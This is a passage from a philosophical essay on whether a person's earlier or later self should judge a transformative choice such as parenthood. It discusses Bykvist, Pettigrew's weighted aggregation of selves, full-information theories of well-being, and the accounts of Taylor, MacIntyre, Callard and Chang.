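Bykvist's solution to the marriage case is to compare how a person would feel about each life while leading it, ignoring how she would feel about the life she doesn't lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if she marries she will rate married life at 3 and single life at 6, and if she stays single she will rate single life at −1 and married life at 2. Either way, she will prefer the life she didn't choose. On Bykvist's view she should marry, because she would rate married life at 3 while living it and single life at −1 while living it. Once married, she will envy single people, but her rating of 6 doesn't count because she would not rate single life that highly if she were single.

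This rule gives an answer where the later-preferences rule gave none, and it also avoids a contradiction. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that a theory of well-being risks incoherence if it lets preferences settle what is better for a person and desires settle what is good for her. In the marriage example, married life is good for the woman, because she desires it when she has it, and single life is bad for her. Yet if she marries she will prefer to be single, which would make single life better for her. A bad life would then be better for her than a good one. The contradiction disappears if her opinion of the life she isn't leading doesn't count.

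Bykvist asks what is prudent, meaning what is best for the person herself. He can accept that the nobleman has moral reasons to give his land away even if the nobleman would be more satisfied as a rich conservative. Cases in which a person rejects a life without thinking it immoral are harder. The man who feared becoming boring would presumably have rated fatherhood highly once he was a father, and he knew it. Bykvist's rule ignores the man's objection to becoming that kind of person. It also depends on comparing numerical ratings made by two different selves.

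### A weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes that all of a person's selves should count in her decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Open for Debate blog, he compares a person to a collective whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole collective and will soon hand that power to a successor. Because its decisions affect later members, it owes them some consideration, as an official does to the people she serves.

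The value of an option is then the sum of each self's utility for it, multiplied by that self's weight:

V(option) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew calls the weighted sum of the selves' utilities the aggregate utility. If an option's outcome is uncertain, the person uses the aggregate utility in place of her own utility in the expected utility formula, but keeps her present probabilities. She doesn't need to average probabilities because all her selves want true beliefs. None of them can complain if she uses her present estimate of the facts, which should already take into account what she knows about the other selves' opinions. But a later self could reasonably complain if she used only her present desires.

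A woman is deciding whether to have a child, and we assign a new set of invented utilities. Each later self rates only the life she leads, so this method also ignores what a parent thinks of the childless life she gave up.

| | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 10 |
| Later self who leads that life | 12 | 9 |

Let *a* be the weight of the present self, so that the later self has weight 1 − *a*. The two options score as follows:

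- parenthood: 4*a* + 12(1 − *a*) = 12 − 8*a*
- childlessness: 10*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 + *a*

Parenthood scores higher than childlessness if 12 − 8*a* is greater than 9 + *a*, that is, if *a* is below 1/3. If the two selves count equally, parenthood scores 8 and childlessness 9.5, so she should stay childless.

The result also depends on how she divides her life into selves. If she counts each of the next fifty years as a separate self and gives all fifty-one selves equal weight, her present self gets only 1/51 of the weight and parenthood easily comes out as the better choice. Pettigrew notes that people who choose careers when young have many more future selves than present and past ones.

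Now suppose that the later parent's utility for parenthood is 18 instead of 12, and that both selves still have a weight of 1/2. Parenthood now scores (4 + 18)/2 = 11, against 9.5 for childlessness, so she should have the child. Her present desires and the weights have not changed, so the decision depends on whether 12 or 18 is the right number for her later self.

### Putting two selves on one scale

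The usual way to measure a person's utility, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses her attitudes to gambles. It assigns numbers to her worst and best outcomes, which form the two ends of a scale. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome lies 70% of the way up the scale. These two numbers are arbitrary, much as a thermometer can be marked in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

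A person's preferences do not fix the scale of the numbers used to represent them. Suppose a parent gives 12 to ordinary parenthood, 6 to seeing her child only at weekends and 0 to losing all contact. Multiplying each number by 1.5 gives 18, 9 and 0, without changing how she ranks the outcomes or which gambles she accepts. Both sets of numbers describe her preferences equally well, but averaging one set or the other with her earlier self's numbers can lead to opposite decisions. Economists have long faced the same difficulty when comparing the utilities of different people. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising it, in 2015, for the different selves of one person.

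Pettigrew thinks there is a fact about how the utilities of two selves compare. He takes utility to measure how strongly someone desires an outcome, which also shows in how much she hopes for it and how disappointed she is to lose it. He considers several ways to put two selves' utilities on a common scale.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people can rank situations that include which person they would be. A woman might judge whether she would rather be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another. If she judges accurately, her ranking puts Ben and Camille on a single scale. But she has to imagine their desires from the inside, and Pettigrew doubts that a person can do this for a transformed later self, as does Paul. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that rankings like Harsanyi's make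 better sense than critics have supposed but are still an unpromising way to compare people's well-being.

Another suggestion is to assign every self a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible disasters. Each new disaster becomes the 0 and raises his utility for the outcomes above it, so he ends up with a higher utility for lemon ice cream just because he imagined something worse. Something similar may well happen to a new parent, who can now imagine the death of her child. It would be odd if this fear alone raised her utility for an ordinary day.

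A better idea is to look for things that the person values as much after the change as before. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and a job in conservation. She knows from research that police officers tend to come to value conformity more, and that she would probably come to value being an officer more too. She would presumably still like chocolate ice cream after the training. But utilities belong to whole outcomes, and any outcome in which she eats ice cream as an officer includes being an officer, which she would by then value more than she does now. Only the difference in utility between eating chocolate and eating vanilla would stay the same.

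A constant difference like this fixes the size of the units on the later self's scale but not its zero point. In an ordinary average this would not matter, because moving one person's zero would add the same amount to every option's score. But the parent in the example exists only if the woman has the child. Adding 4 to all the parent's utilities, so that 12 becomes 16, reverses the decision by raising parenthood's score from 8 to 10 while childlessness stays at 9.5.

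Pettigrew's matching intervals solution measures the change in a desire against a difference that the person already feels. Suppose the woman now gives 10 to childlessness, 4 to parenthood and 2 to moving back in with her own parents. She might judge that having a child would increase her desire for parenthood by as much as she now prefers childlessness to moving back home. That gap is 8, so her later utility for parenthood is 4 + 8 = 12. Suppose she also gives 0 to parenthood in poverty now, and judges that having a child would increase her desire for it by the gap of 6 between childlessness and ordinary parenthood. Her later utility for it is then 6. These two matches fix the zero and the unit of her later utility scale.

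Under this method, people only have to compare differences in the strength of desires, not say how strong any desire is in absolute terms. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable. It may be for someone who has been through the change and remembers her old desires well, but the woman who has to decide has not been through it yet. If Paul is right that she cannot imagine what she will care about as a parent, it is hard to see how she could judge how much she will care about it.

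Elsewhere in the book, Pettigrew gives Paul much the same reply as Dougherty and colleagues did, that a person can estimate her later utility from evidence about other people. Sarah Moss objects that statistics about others do not give the kind of knowledge a decision needs. Pettigrew agrees that a few thin statistics are not enough, but he thinks better use of such evidence can justify a person's probabilities even if it does not give her knowledge. Parents who remember how they felt before having children would be more useful here than parents who can report only how happy they are now.

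She may not need an exact figure either. At equal weights, parenthood wins if the later parent's utility for it is above 15, because (4 + 15)/2 is 9.5. If everything she learns from parents suggests a figure around 12, or around 25, her uncertainty does not affect her choice. It does when the likely values fall on both sides of 15, as they might for many people who find the decision hard.

### Setting the weights

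Pettigrew believes that rationality puts very few limits on the weights. In the second half of his book he describes considerations that a person might reasonably use to set them. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves to whom one is more closely connected. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by sacrifices by one self that benefit another.

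Philosophers disagree about whether past preferences should count in a present decision. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin offered a counterexample, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If only present and future preferences count, he should call one, and many people find this hard to accept. Pettigrew does not think the example works. He suspects that the man is still an atheist at heart, and that calling the priest would mean giving in to a temptation to act against his present values. Pettigrew contrasts this man with a woman who converts while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Her values really have changed, and it seems fine for her to act on her new faith.

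Pettigrew's own argument begins with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her as a child and wanted her to go to university. If Roshni is slightly inclined not to go, and her grandmother's wish tips the balance, nobody would say she had reasoned badly. Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent years practising music and studying, partly so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and began to care about particle physics. Now, on the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a physics place that she earned through her earlier hard work. Pettigrew thinks she may give her earlier self's wishes some weight, as Roshni does her grandmother's. The comparison is plausible, but it shows only that Blandine may do this, not that she must. Roshni's grandmother is a different person who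 never got what she worked for, while Blandine herself will enjoy the physics.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives little practical guidance because it puts so few limits on the weights. In the child example, the woman can justify having a child by giving her present self a weight of 0.2, or justify not having one by giving it a weight of 0.5. The formula rules out only choices that lose under every weighting. Burri thinks it can be used to check a decision someone has already made, but does little to help her make one. She also doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better.

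Arif Ahmed has raised a different objection to Parfit's view that a person may care less about selves who are less connected to her, and Pettigrew discusses it at length. Ahmed argues that such a person can be exploited. For example, at forty Fernando gives most weight to his current self and pays £100 to a firm to commit his money to charity. At sixty-five he gives most weight to the self he has become and pays another £100 to cancel the commitment. He has lost £200 and is back where he started, like Arntzenius's customer with the orange juice. If he always gave every self the same weight, including past ones, he would reach the same total at both ages and never pay to reverse himself.

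Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation is a sign of irrationality. He adds that equal weights might alienate a person from her own decisions, because her present values would have so little influence on them. The denial fits his picture of a person as a collective. Two lobbyists who cancel out each other's work waste money between them, but neither need be irrational. This will not reassure anyone who thinks of Fernando as a single person who has lost £200.

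A person might also consider her present wishes about what kind of person to become. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. Pettigrew considers letting such higher-order wishes settle the choice, but rejects this because it would give them a veto over all the person's other values. Strohmaier (2021), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks they deserve more space than the book gives them. They could affect the weights without having a veto. Giang could give extra weight to the more playful man he wants to be, and the man who hated the idea of becoming boring could give less weight to the contented father.

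### Becoming easily satisfied

If later preferences count, a person can raise her score by learning to like whatever she is likely to get. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. He imagines someone in an oppressive society who could either campaign against the oppression or get used to it. Suppose the person considers his past, present and future selves and gives each a weight of 1/3. If he campaigns, society improves somewhat and his values stay the same, so each self values the result at 4 and the weighted total is 4. If he adapts, his past and present selves value the unimproved society at 2, but his future self values it at some higher number *k*. The weighted total is then (2 + 2 + *k*)/3, which is more than 4 if *k* is above 8, so on this calculation he ought to adapt rather than campaign.

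Bykvist's rule has the same problem more directly, because it depends only on how satisfied the person would be in each life. Giving later selves less weight raises the level of later enthusiasm needed to outweigh the present self's preferences, but for any fixed weight above zero, some level will be enough. If the woman deciding about a child gives her present self a weight of 0.9, parenthood still comes out ahead once the later parent's utility for it exceeds 63.

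Giving later selves no weight would prevent this, but the hiker would then have no reason to worry about his future pain unless he cared about it now. Pettigrew considers giving zero weight to selves with values that nobody should have, such as approval of oppression. That would exclude the worst cases, but not the case of a person who drops her ambitions for harmless ones that are easier to fulfil, which others might call selling out.

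Pettigrew's main remedy is to give a later self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. Only values that matter to the decision count, so a changed view of outcomes the person thinks impossible makes no difference. Under this rule, the more Fernando's retired self wants to keep the money, the less influence that self has. Pettigrew concludes that the stronger preference and the reduced influence balance out, so Fernando still opts in.

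Whether they balance out depends on how quickly the weight falls. In the example of the child, let *d* be the difference between the present and later self's utility for the life in question. Suppose the later self's weight is 5/(5 + *d*) and the present self gets the remaining weight. If the later parent assigns parenthood a utility of 12, *d* is 8 and the score is about 7.1. If she assigns it 18, *d* is 14 and the score is about 7.7. However enthusiastic she becomes, the score never reaches 9, while childlessness scores about 9.2. A weight of 1/(1 + √*d*) falls too slowly. Parenthood still loses when she assigns it 18, but it wins when she assigns it 53. In that case *d* is 49, her weight is 1/8 and parenthood scores about 10.1, against 9.5 for childlessness. To keep a large enough later utility from making parenthood win, the weight has to shrink at least in inverse proportion to the difference,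 and the resulting limit on parenthood's score has to be below the score for childlessness.

A different remedy would be to discount only the later preferences that the choice creates. The hiker will hate pain whatever he does today, so his later suffering would count in full. The man who learns to love oppression could not use his new love as a reason to acquire it. This resembles Caspar Hare's rule that people cannot justify an act by a fact that depends on their performing it. But at sixty-five Fernando will want to keep his money whether or not he signs now, so his later preference would count fully against the charity. This remedy would also leave out the love that a parent would come to feel for her child, which many people think should count for something.

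Pettigrew's remedy also has a drawback, since it makes large improvements in a person's values count for little. Burri gives the example of Fernanda, whose wishes are the reverse of Fernando's. She would now like to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she knows that once retired she will want to give the money to charity. Because her later values are further from her present ones, Pettigrew's remedy favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later self more weight because its preferences are morally better. Burri notes that Pettigrew seems at one point to recommend charity to Fernando for the same moral reason. Pettigrew's formula allows this extra weight, but the distance between earlier and later preferences is the same in Fernando's case and Fernanda's, so the reason for the weight has to come from a view about which preferences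 are better.

The problem also arises outside morality. A man might learn to be content with a modest career because he has lost hope of anything better, or because he has stopped caring about impressing people. The two later selves could be equally satisfied and equally far from his present values, so weighting them by that distance would treat them alike. He could give the second more weight only if he had some reason to think it was a better judge of his life.

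## What could make the later self a better judge

The man who has stopped caring about impressing people may well judge his career better than his younger self did. He has lived both with that ambition and without it. He may now understand why praise never satisfied him for long, and he may have spent years trying to care less about it. Any of these facts would be a better reason to trust his judgment than the fact that it came later. They also begin to fill a gap in Harman's condition. Harman requires a later self to be no worse placed to judge, but says little about what would make her better placed.

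People whose judgement seems to have got worse can often make the same claims, so it matters whether anyone can check them without sharing the later self's values. The earlier self has to decide before she acquires those values, so evidence that convinces only people who hold them will not help her.

### Knowing both ways of life

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed that anyone who wants to compare two pleasures should ask people who know both. If almost all of these competent judges prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, applies the idea to a person's own good. If she is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being. This suggests an argument for trusting the later self:

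1. If someone knows two ways of life and prefers one of them for its own sake, that one is better for her.
2. The earlier self knows only one of the two lives, but the later self knows both.
3. The later self prefers the life she has now.
4. So the life she has now is better for her, whatever the earlier self thought.

The argument works for the traveller who comes to love durian, since she still remembers pineapple and can order either tomorrow. It works less well for parents, because premise 2 is not quite true of them. A woman who had a child at thirty knows what it was like to be childless at twenty-five, but she doesn't know what it is like to be childless at fifty, which is part of the life she gave up.

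Mill also wanted judges who could still enjoy both pleasures. He thought a taste for the higher pleasures dies easily if people neglect it, and he gave no weight to the preference of someone who had lost it. This condition would exclude many later selves. For example, a father may no longer enjoy an evening of clever talk. He remembers that he used to enjoy such evenings, but he may not remember what he enjoyed about them.

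Charles Taylor objects to premise 1 in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. He thinks that preferring something, or even being unable to help wanting it, does not show that it is worth wanting. A hopeless addiction to smoking, for example, would not prove that he ought to smoke. Taylor distinguishes goals that lose their claim on us when we stop wanting them, such as an ice cream after lunch, from goals that we would be worse people for no longer wanting. The man who feared becoming boring seems to have seen lively company as the second kind of goal, so his later preference for family life would not have reassured him.

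Competent judges may also prefer whichever life they came to last. Sobel remarks that a careful test of ice cream flavours might vary the order of tasting. For some ways of life, researchers could similarly compare people who lived them in different orders. Suppose 100 people have moved from the city to the country, 100 others have moved the other way, and everyone has spent ten years in each place. If 80 of the first group and 70 of the second prefer the country, most people prefer the country whichever came last. If 80 of the first group prefer the country and 80 of the second prefer the city, most people prefer wherever they ended up, and their preferences are little evidence of which life is better. The groups may differ in other ways, since people usually have reasons for moving, but the comparison does not assume that either group is right.

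This comparison is impossible for some of the most drastic changes. People can lose a faith as well as find one, but a parent cannot become someone who has never had a child.

### The fully informed self

Several philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, developed ideas like Mill's into theories of what is good for a person. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her options, including what it would be like to live each of them. Her actual desires can't settle the matter, because she may want to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains bleach. What a fully informed self would want for her own life can't settle it either. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully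 informed self already knows the time, so she doesn't want to look it up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want her ordinary self to want.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of the appeal of linking a person's good to her motives. If her good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

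On such a theory, a later self would have authority because she is closer to being fully informed. But she may have come to know more about one option and less about another. A parent of ten years knows far more about parenthood than she once did, and she may have forgotten much of how she spent her time before she had children.

David Enoch asks why a theory that grounds value in desires should require those desires to be informed. It makes sense to keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argues that correcting someone's desires likewise makes sense if they are meant to track a good that exists independently of them, but not if they make things good. On his argument, requiring information fits the evidence claim but not the constitutive claim.

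Sobel answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like, so that she wants the option itself rather than a mistaken picture of it. This may be why people take so much trouble over a tasting, even though nobody thinks there is a correct favourite flavour apart from what the taster likes.

Sobel's answer supports listening to a later self to the extent that she has learned what an option is like. But a transformation usually also changes what motivates her, and his answer gives no reason to defer to that change. Cleaning the palate helps a taster discover which flavour she likes. If one flavour permanently altered her palate, her preference would depend on whether she had tried it.

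### Whether one judge can hold every experience

Connie Rosati (1995) raises a related difficulty about choices such as that between a religious and a secular life. She asks whether a person can evaluate the options only from inside one of them. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper sets out two objections she makes to full-information accounts.

One objection is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and her fully informed self may care about other things. For example, a man may freely point out his friends' faults. His informed self needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but the man himself may lack it. He may then be no more moved by this adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the advice of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would be so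 indifferent.

Rosati's other objection is that the adviser could not exist. Choosing between flavours doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which capacities to keep. To appreciate either life fully, a person would already need to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either.

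Norlin thinks that Rosati shows only how hard it is to imagine such an adviser, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. A real later self might come close to this more modest standard. But if what a person can know depends on her character, the earlier and later selves may each meet the standard and still disagree.

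According to the blog post *More about MacIntyre* (2006), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a person in Ireland in 1700 who knows two ways of life from the inside. She can live among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. With the Irish she has to call one place Doire Colmcille, a name that recalls a saint, while the settlers call it Londonderry. She is fluent in both ways of talking, but this does not give her a third that favours neither side.

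Sobel defends the idea of informed desire against Enoch, but he had earlier called its most ambitious version unworkable, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994). As the LessWrong post explains, he starts from the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who leaves a city career for a monastery cannot find out what the place is like for a monk who has never wanted to leave it. So the judge would have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

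Sobel thinks this procedure would fail in several ways. Suddenly remembering a life among many others might be very unlike living it, so the judge might still misjudge it. The process might drive her mad. She might also become so used to better things that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as someone might judge his life after severe brain damage by comparing it with his life before. And because a person's outlook changes with time, she would have a series of fully informed selves, who might give conflicting advice. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general complaint that the limits full information removes are part of what makes people value things as they do.

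A real later self is in a worse position to judge than Sobel's imaginary judge. She has lived two lives in a fixed order, without forgetting the first before starting the second, and she now remembers the first with the feelings she acquired in the second.

*Against utilitarianism*, a discussion thread with a survey by gwern, collects replies to Sobel's objections. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being exact, as ordinary comparisons of ice creams are. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from the facts about it without adopting its point of view. One commenter says anyone can tell that a person who spends the day reading a good book has a better day than one who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. These replies seem right about easy comparisons, and they show that Sobel's objections do not make all judgements about lives impossible.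 But people seldom need a later self's advice about easy comparisons, and in hard cases they often agree on the facts and disagree about how much they matter.

The LessWrong post discusses a proposal to design advanced AI systems that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain, so that no single version has to hold every experience. This resembles Pettigrew's collective of selves and has a similar problem, because the outcome depends on who gets a vote. The post warns that selecting versions at random could give the vote to mad ones.

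The later self's advantage in knowledge may also be smaller than premise 2 suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amy Kind's view that imagination works by degrees, so a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly thinks that people often fail to imagine an experience because they have overlooked some detail that someone else could tell them. An earlier self who doubts that her later self would know better could ask people who have made the change for such details and see whether they alter her view.

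One test of a later self's judgment is whether she still understands the life she left. If a new parent can describe the pleasures of a childless life in a way that contented childless people recognise, she has probably kept enough of her old outlook to compare the two lives. If she can describe it only as selfish or empty, she probably hasn't. The test does not assume that parenthood is better, though passing it would not show that her preference is right.

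### Explaining the earlier self's mistake

Taylor's own account gives less importance to how much a person has experienced. He thinks moral argument usually starts from something the other person already accepts and shows him what he is committed to once he stops being confused. Even the Nazis, he observes, did not openly reject the ban on murdering human beings. They claimed their victims were not really human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. On this view, we may not need a neutral judge to compare two outlooks from outside. We can instead ask whether the change from one to the other was a gain or a loss in understanding.

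Taylor takes this idea from MacIntyre. MacIntyre (1977), in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, begins with people whose understanding of their own lives collapses, such as a man who thinks that his colleagues value him until his employer suddenly fires him. MacIntyre's essay holds that such a crisis ends when the person finds a new story about what has happened to him. The story has to explain how he could intelligibly have held his old beliefs and also how they could have misled him so badly. Applied to a change of values, the argument is as follows:

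1. The earlier self recognised a problem that she could not solve within her own outlook.
2. The later outlook solves it, and explains both why the earlier one seemed right and where it went wrong.
3. The earlier outlook cannot give an equally good explanation of the later one.
4. A change that meets these conditions is a gain in understanding.
5. So the later self is the better judge of the matters that the problem concerned.

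Taylor illustrates the conditions with physics. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, and they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball moving after it leaves the barrel. Galileo and his successors held that continued motion needs no explanation. Their theory fitted the facts better and also explained why the Aristotelians had struggled. The Aristotelians could offer no such explanation of their opponents' position, so only the move from Aristotle to Galileo makes sense as progress.

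Premise 1 may be stricter than it needs to be. Many earlier thinkers wanted to understand the meaningful order of things and how to live in harmony with it, so they did not regard control over nature as the mark of knowledge. Taylor thinks that neither they nor the people who did could have won a debate held before either side had any results. But the older view implied that practical tinkering would never lead to exact and general truths. Once it had, the older thinkers had reason to acknowledge a success they could not explain. Similarly, an earlier self might have no complaint about her own outlook but still have to admit that her later self had achieved something she thought impossible.

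Taylor thinks some moral changes have this structure. Eighteenth-century crowds who watched an executioner torture a man for trying to kill the king thought pain mattered, but they also thought a terrible crime had to be undone by a terrible punishment, which would restore an order that included both society and the cosmos. When people stop believing in that order, they lose the reason that outweighed their concern about pain, and it becomes rational to give that concern a more central place.

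The man who became boring does not fit this pattern so well. He may always have seen something good in family life while caring more about lively company. Fatherhood would count as a gain in Taylor's sense only if it corrected a belief that had made him put lively company first, such as the belief that parents only pretend to be happy. Ullmann-Margalit describes a change in his priorities but no such correction. The army recruit doesn't fit either, if she was content with her laziness and the army gave her no reason to think she had been mistaken about it. So fewer later selves have authority on this argument than on an appeal to experience, and a later self who is merely satisfied has none.

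### A conversion and a loss of faith

Religious change is harder to assess, because people can tell a convincing story about a change in either direction. Two invented people illustrate this. Peter is an atheist who believes that people give their lives meaning through what they achieve. He achieves most of what he wanted but finds it unsatisfying. He also feels guilty about how he treated his brother, who has since died. He tells himself that the guilt is left over from his upbringing and that nobody remains who could forgive him, but he cannot dismiss it. Eventually he becomes a Christian. He now thinks that achievement disappointed him because people need God, and that his guilt was a response to a real wrong, which God can forgive. He thinks he held his old outlook because relying on himself had worked well for years and pride kept him from noticing what it left out.

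Anna is a Christian who believes that God answers her prayers. Her young niece dies of a painful illness although the whole parish has prayed for her. Anna has often told other people that such things are a mystery, and she realises that she would not accept this excuse in any other part of life. She loses her faith. She now thinks that people fall ill regardless of what they deserve, so there was no hidden reason for her niece's illness. She can also explain why she used to believe. Everyone she trusted shared her faith, it comforted her, and she remembered the prayers that seemed to work and forgot the others.

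Peter and Anna both had a problem they recognised at the time, and both have found a solution that explains their earlier error. It is less clear whether they satisfy premise 3. An atheist could say that Peter was grieving and believed what he needed to believe. A Christian could say that Anna had expected God to protect her family from illness, and has lost only a childish idea of him. Deciding whether these explanations are as good as Peter's and Anna's own requires deciding whether people need God, which Peter and Anna disagree about.

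If both changes pass, the argument cannot show that either Peter or Anna is right about God, because they cannot both be right. It may still show smaller gains. Peter has learned that achievement was not enough for him, and Anna has learned that she was making an excuse she did not really believe. The conclusion in step 5 covers only what the original problem concerned, but it is easy to stretch it to a whole way of life.

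Parts of their stories can also be checked. Suppose Anna had kept a list of fifty things she prayed for and fifty similar things she hoped for without praying, and thirty of each came true. Her earlier self, who thought prayer changed what happened, would have had to take this seriously even if she shared none of her later self's views. But the list would not trouble a Christian who prays for other reasons.

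Peter's claim that pride kept him from God is harder to test. Pride could explain any atheist's unbelief, just as wishful thinking could explain any believer's faith, so neither explanation means much without details about the person. This weakness is serious when a group teaches its members that their earlier doubts were a symptom of corruption, because that teaching can explain any objection they once had, and a manipulator can easily supply it.

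Taylor also describes an argument that does not rely on anything the earlier self would have had to concede. A change can count as a gain if it is the kind of step that plausibly removes an error. Someone who walks closer to a figure in a field and sees that it is a scarecrow knows that she sees it better now because she is closer. Peter might say that grief made him honest with himself, and Anna that she finally let herself look at the evidence. But whether grief helps someone see clearly is more disputed than whether walking closer does.

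Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, distinguishes MacIntyre's general account of rational inquiry from MacIntyre's commitment to the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Anna could therefore accept MacIntyre's test without accepting his religious conclusions.

### Having sought the change

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who, unlike Peter and Anna, set out to acquire new values. For example, a student signs up for a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She does not love it yet, so she cannot attend for a music lover's reasons. She is not there only for the marks either, since she could get those in an easier class. She dimly senses something valuable in the music that she cannot yet hear.

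Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she has not fully grasped. It combines motives that move her now, such as the chocolate she promises herself if she stays awake through a symphony, with the value of the music, which she will be able to respond to directly if she succeeds. She knows her present reasons are not quite the right ones and expects to replace them with better ones.

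Callard uses this idea to answer a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether people can create themselves. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has not really made herself different. If they do not follow, it seems arbitrary that she chose them. Callard replies that it is a mistake to look to the earlier self for the justification. The student's early efforts make sense because of the listener she is trying to become, much as a beginner's clumsy sentences make sense as attempts at a language that she does not yet speak. The later self therefore sets the standard, and the earlier self already treats her present taste as something to correct:

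1. The earlier self tried to acquire a value because she had some sense that it was worth having.
2. Someone who tries to acquire a value in this way accepts the judgement of a person who has acquired it over her own.
3. The later self has acquired it.
4. So by the earlier self's own standard, the later self is the better judge of that value.

This gives the later self an authority that the earlier self granted in advance, which the young mother's or the recruit's approval may lack. It also suggests that a big decision is often only one moment in a longer effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about love. Coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does the dinner after that, but people may look back on a relationship of several decades and find that it has changed them completely.

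Callard's account is less plausible when people aspire to something bad. Imagine a young man who admires the gangsters in his neighbourhood and thinks of his own pity as a weakness. He practises being hard on people until he no longer feels pity, and he is proud of the result. He sought the change and looked up to the man he has become, but hardly anyone would consult that man about the value of pity. Callard's defender can say that only something truly valuable can supply a proleptic reason, so the young man merely thought he had one. This answer may be right, but then we can't tell whether the later self has any authority just from the fact that he sought the change, because we must already know whether the value is genuine.

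Premise 2 also creates a bias towards approval. Some students finish the class as bored as they began and decide that classical music is not for them. If we discount their judgement on the grounds that they failed to hear the music properly, almost everyone left will say that it was worth the effort. It would be fairer to ask the bored students too, and to consider whether they tried hard and what they thought was missing.

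The later self's authority should also extend only to the value the student was seeking. She may come out of the class loving Brahms and despising the songs her family sings at parties. She sought the first change, but her earlier self did not agree to be corrected about the songs.

Many of the most important changes fall outside the argument because the person who changed did not seek them. A woman may become pregnant by accident, an emigrant may slowly take on the values of her new country, and Ullmann-Margalit's drifter sees only afterwards where her small steps were leading. The man who became boring wanted a child but dreaded what parenthood would do to him, so his later self cannot claim to be the person he was trying to become. He might still have learned something, but he would need to show it in another way.

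We can find out fairly easily whether a person sought a change, since she may have enrolled in classes, written letters or told her friends before she had the new values. This evidence shows that she once hoped for the change, but whether she was right to hope for it depends on the value itself, which Callard thinks her later self is better able to judge.

A later self sometimes gets what she sought and disapproves of the choice. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) begins with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department a choice of wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, is transformed, and stares silently at the table. When a colleague asks her to say something, she replies that she should have taken the money. If wisdom makes her a better judge, her regret has as much authority as her approval would have had.

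### Making a reason by choosing

Ruth Chang's own theory does not require the later self to have better insight. She distinguishes changes that happen after a choice, such as the effects of military training, from changes that consist in making the choice. Her example of the second is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. The surgeon may become a different person by committing herself to this life, before she treats any patients there.

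Chang thinks that committing oneself to an option can create a new reason for it, whereas most theories of rational choice assume that a person chooses on the basis of reasons she already has. The obvious objection is that people could then justify anything by choosing it, even jumping off a cliff. G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem about a mafioso who resolves to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps. Chang replies that commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons do not settle the question, so that neither option is better and they are not exactly equal either. The mafioso's other reasons do settle the question, so his commitment creates no new reason.

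Suppose a woman has thought hard about having a child and finds that her reasons don't settle the choice. If she commits herself to having one, she gains a new reason to become a parent, and years later she can cite it without claiming that parents know better than other people. If she had committed herself to a childless life instead, she would have had a good reason for that. Chang's theory would thus explain how either choice could be rational, and how either later self could be right to stand by it, without implying that one life is better.

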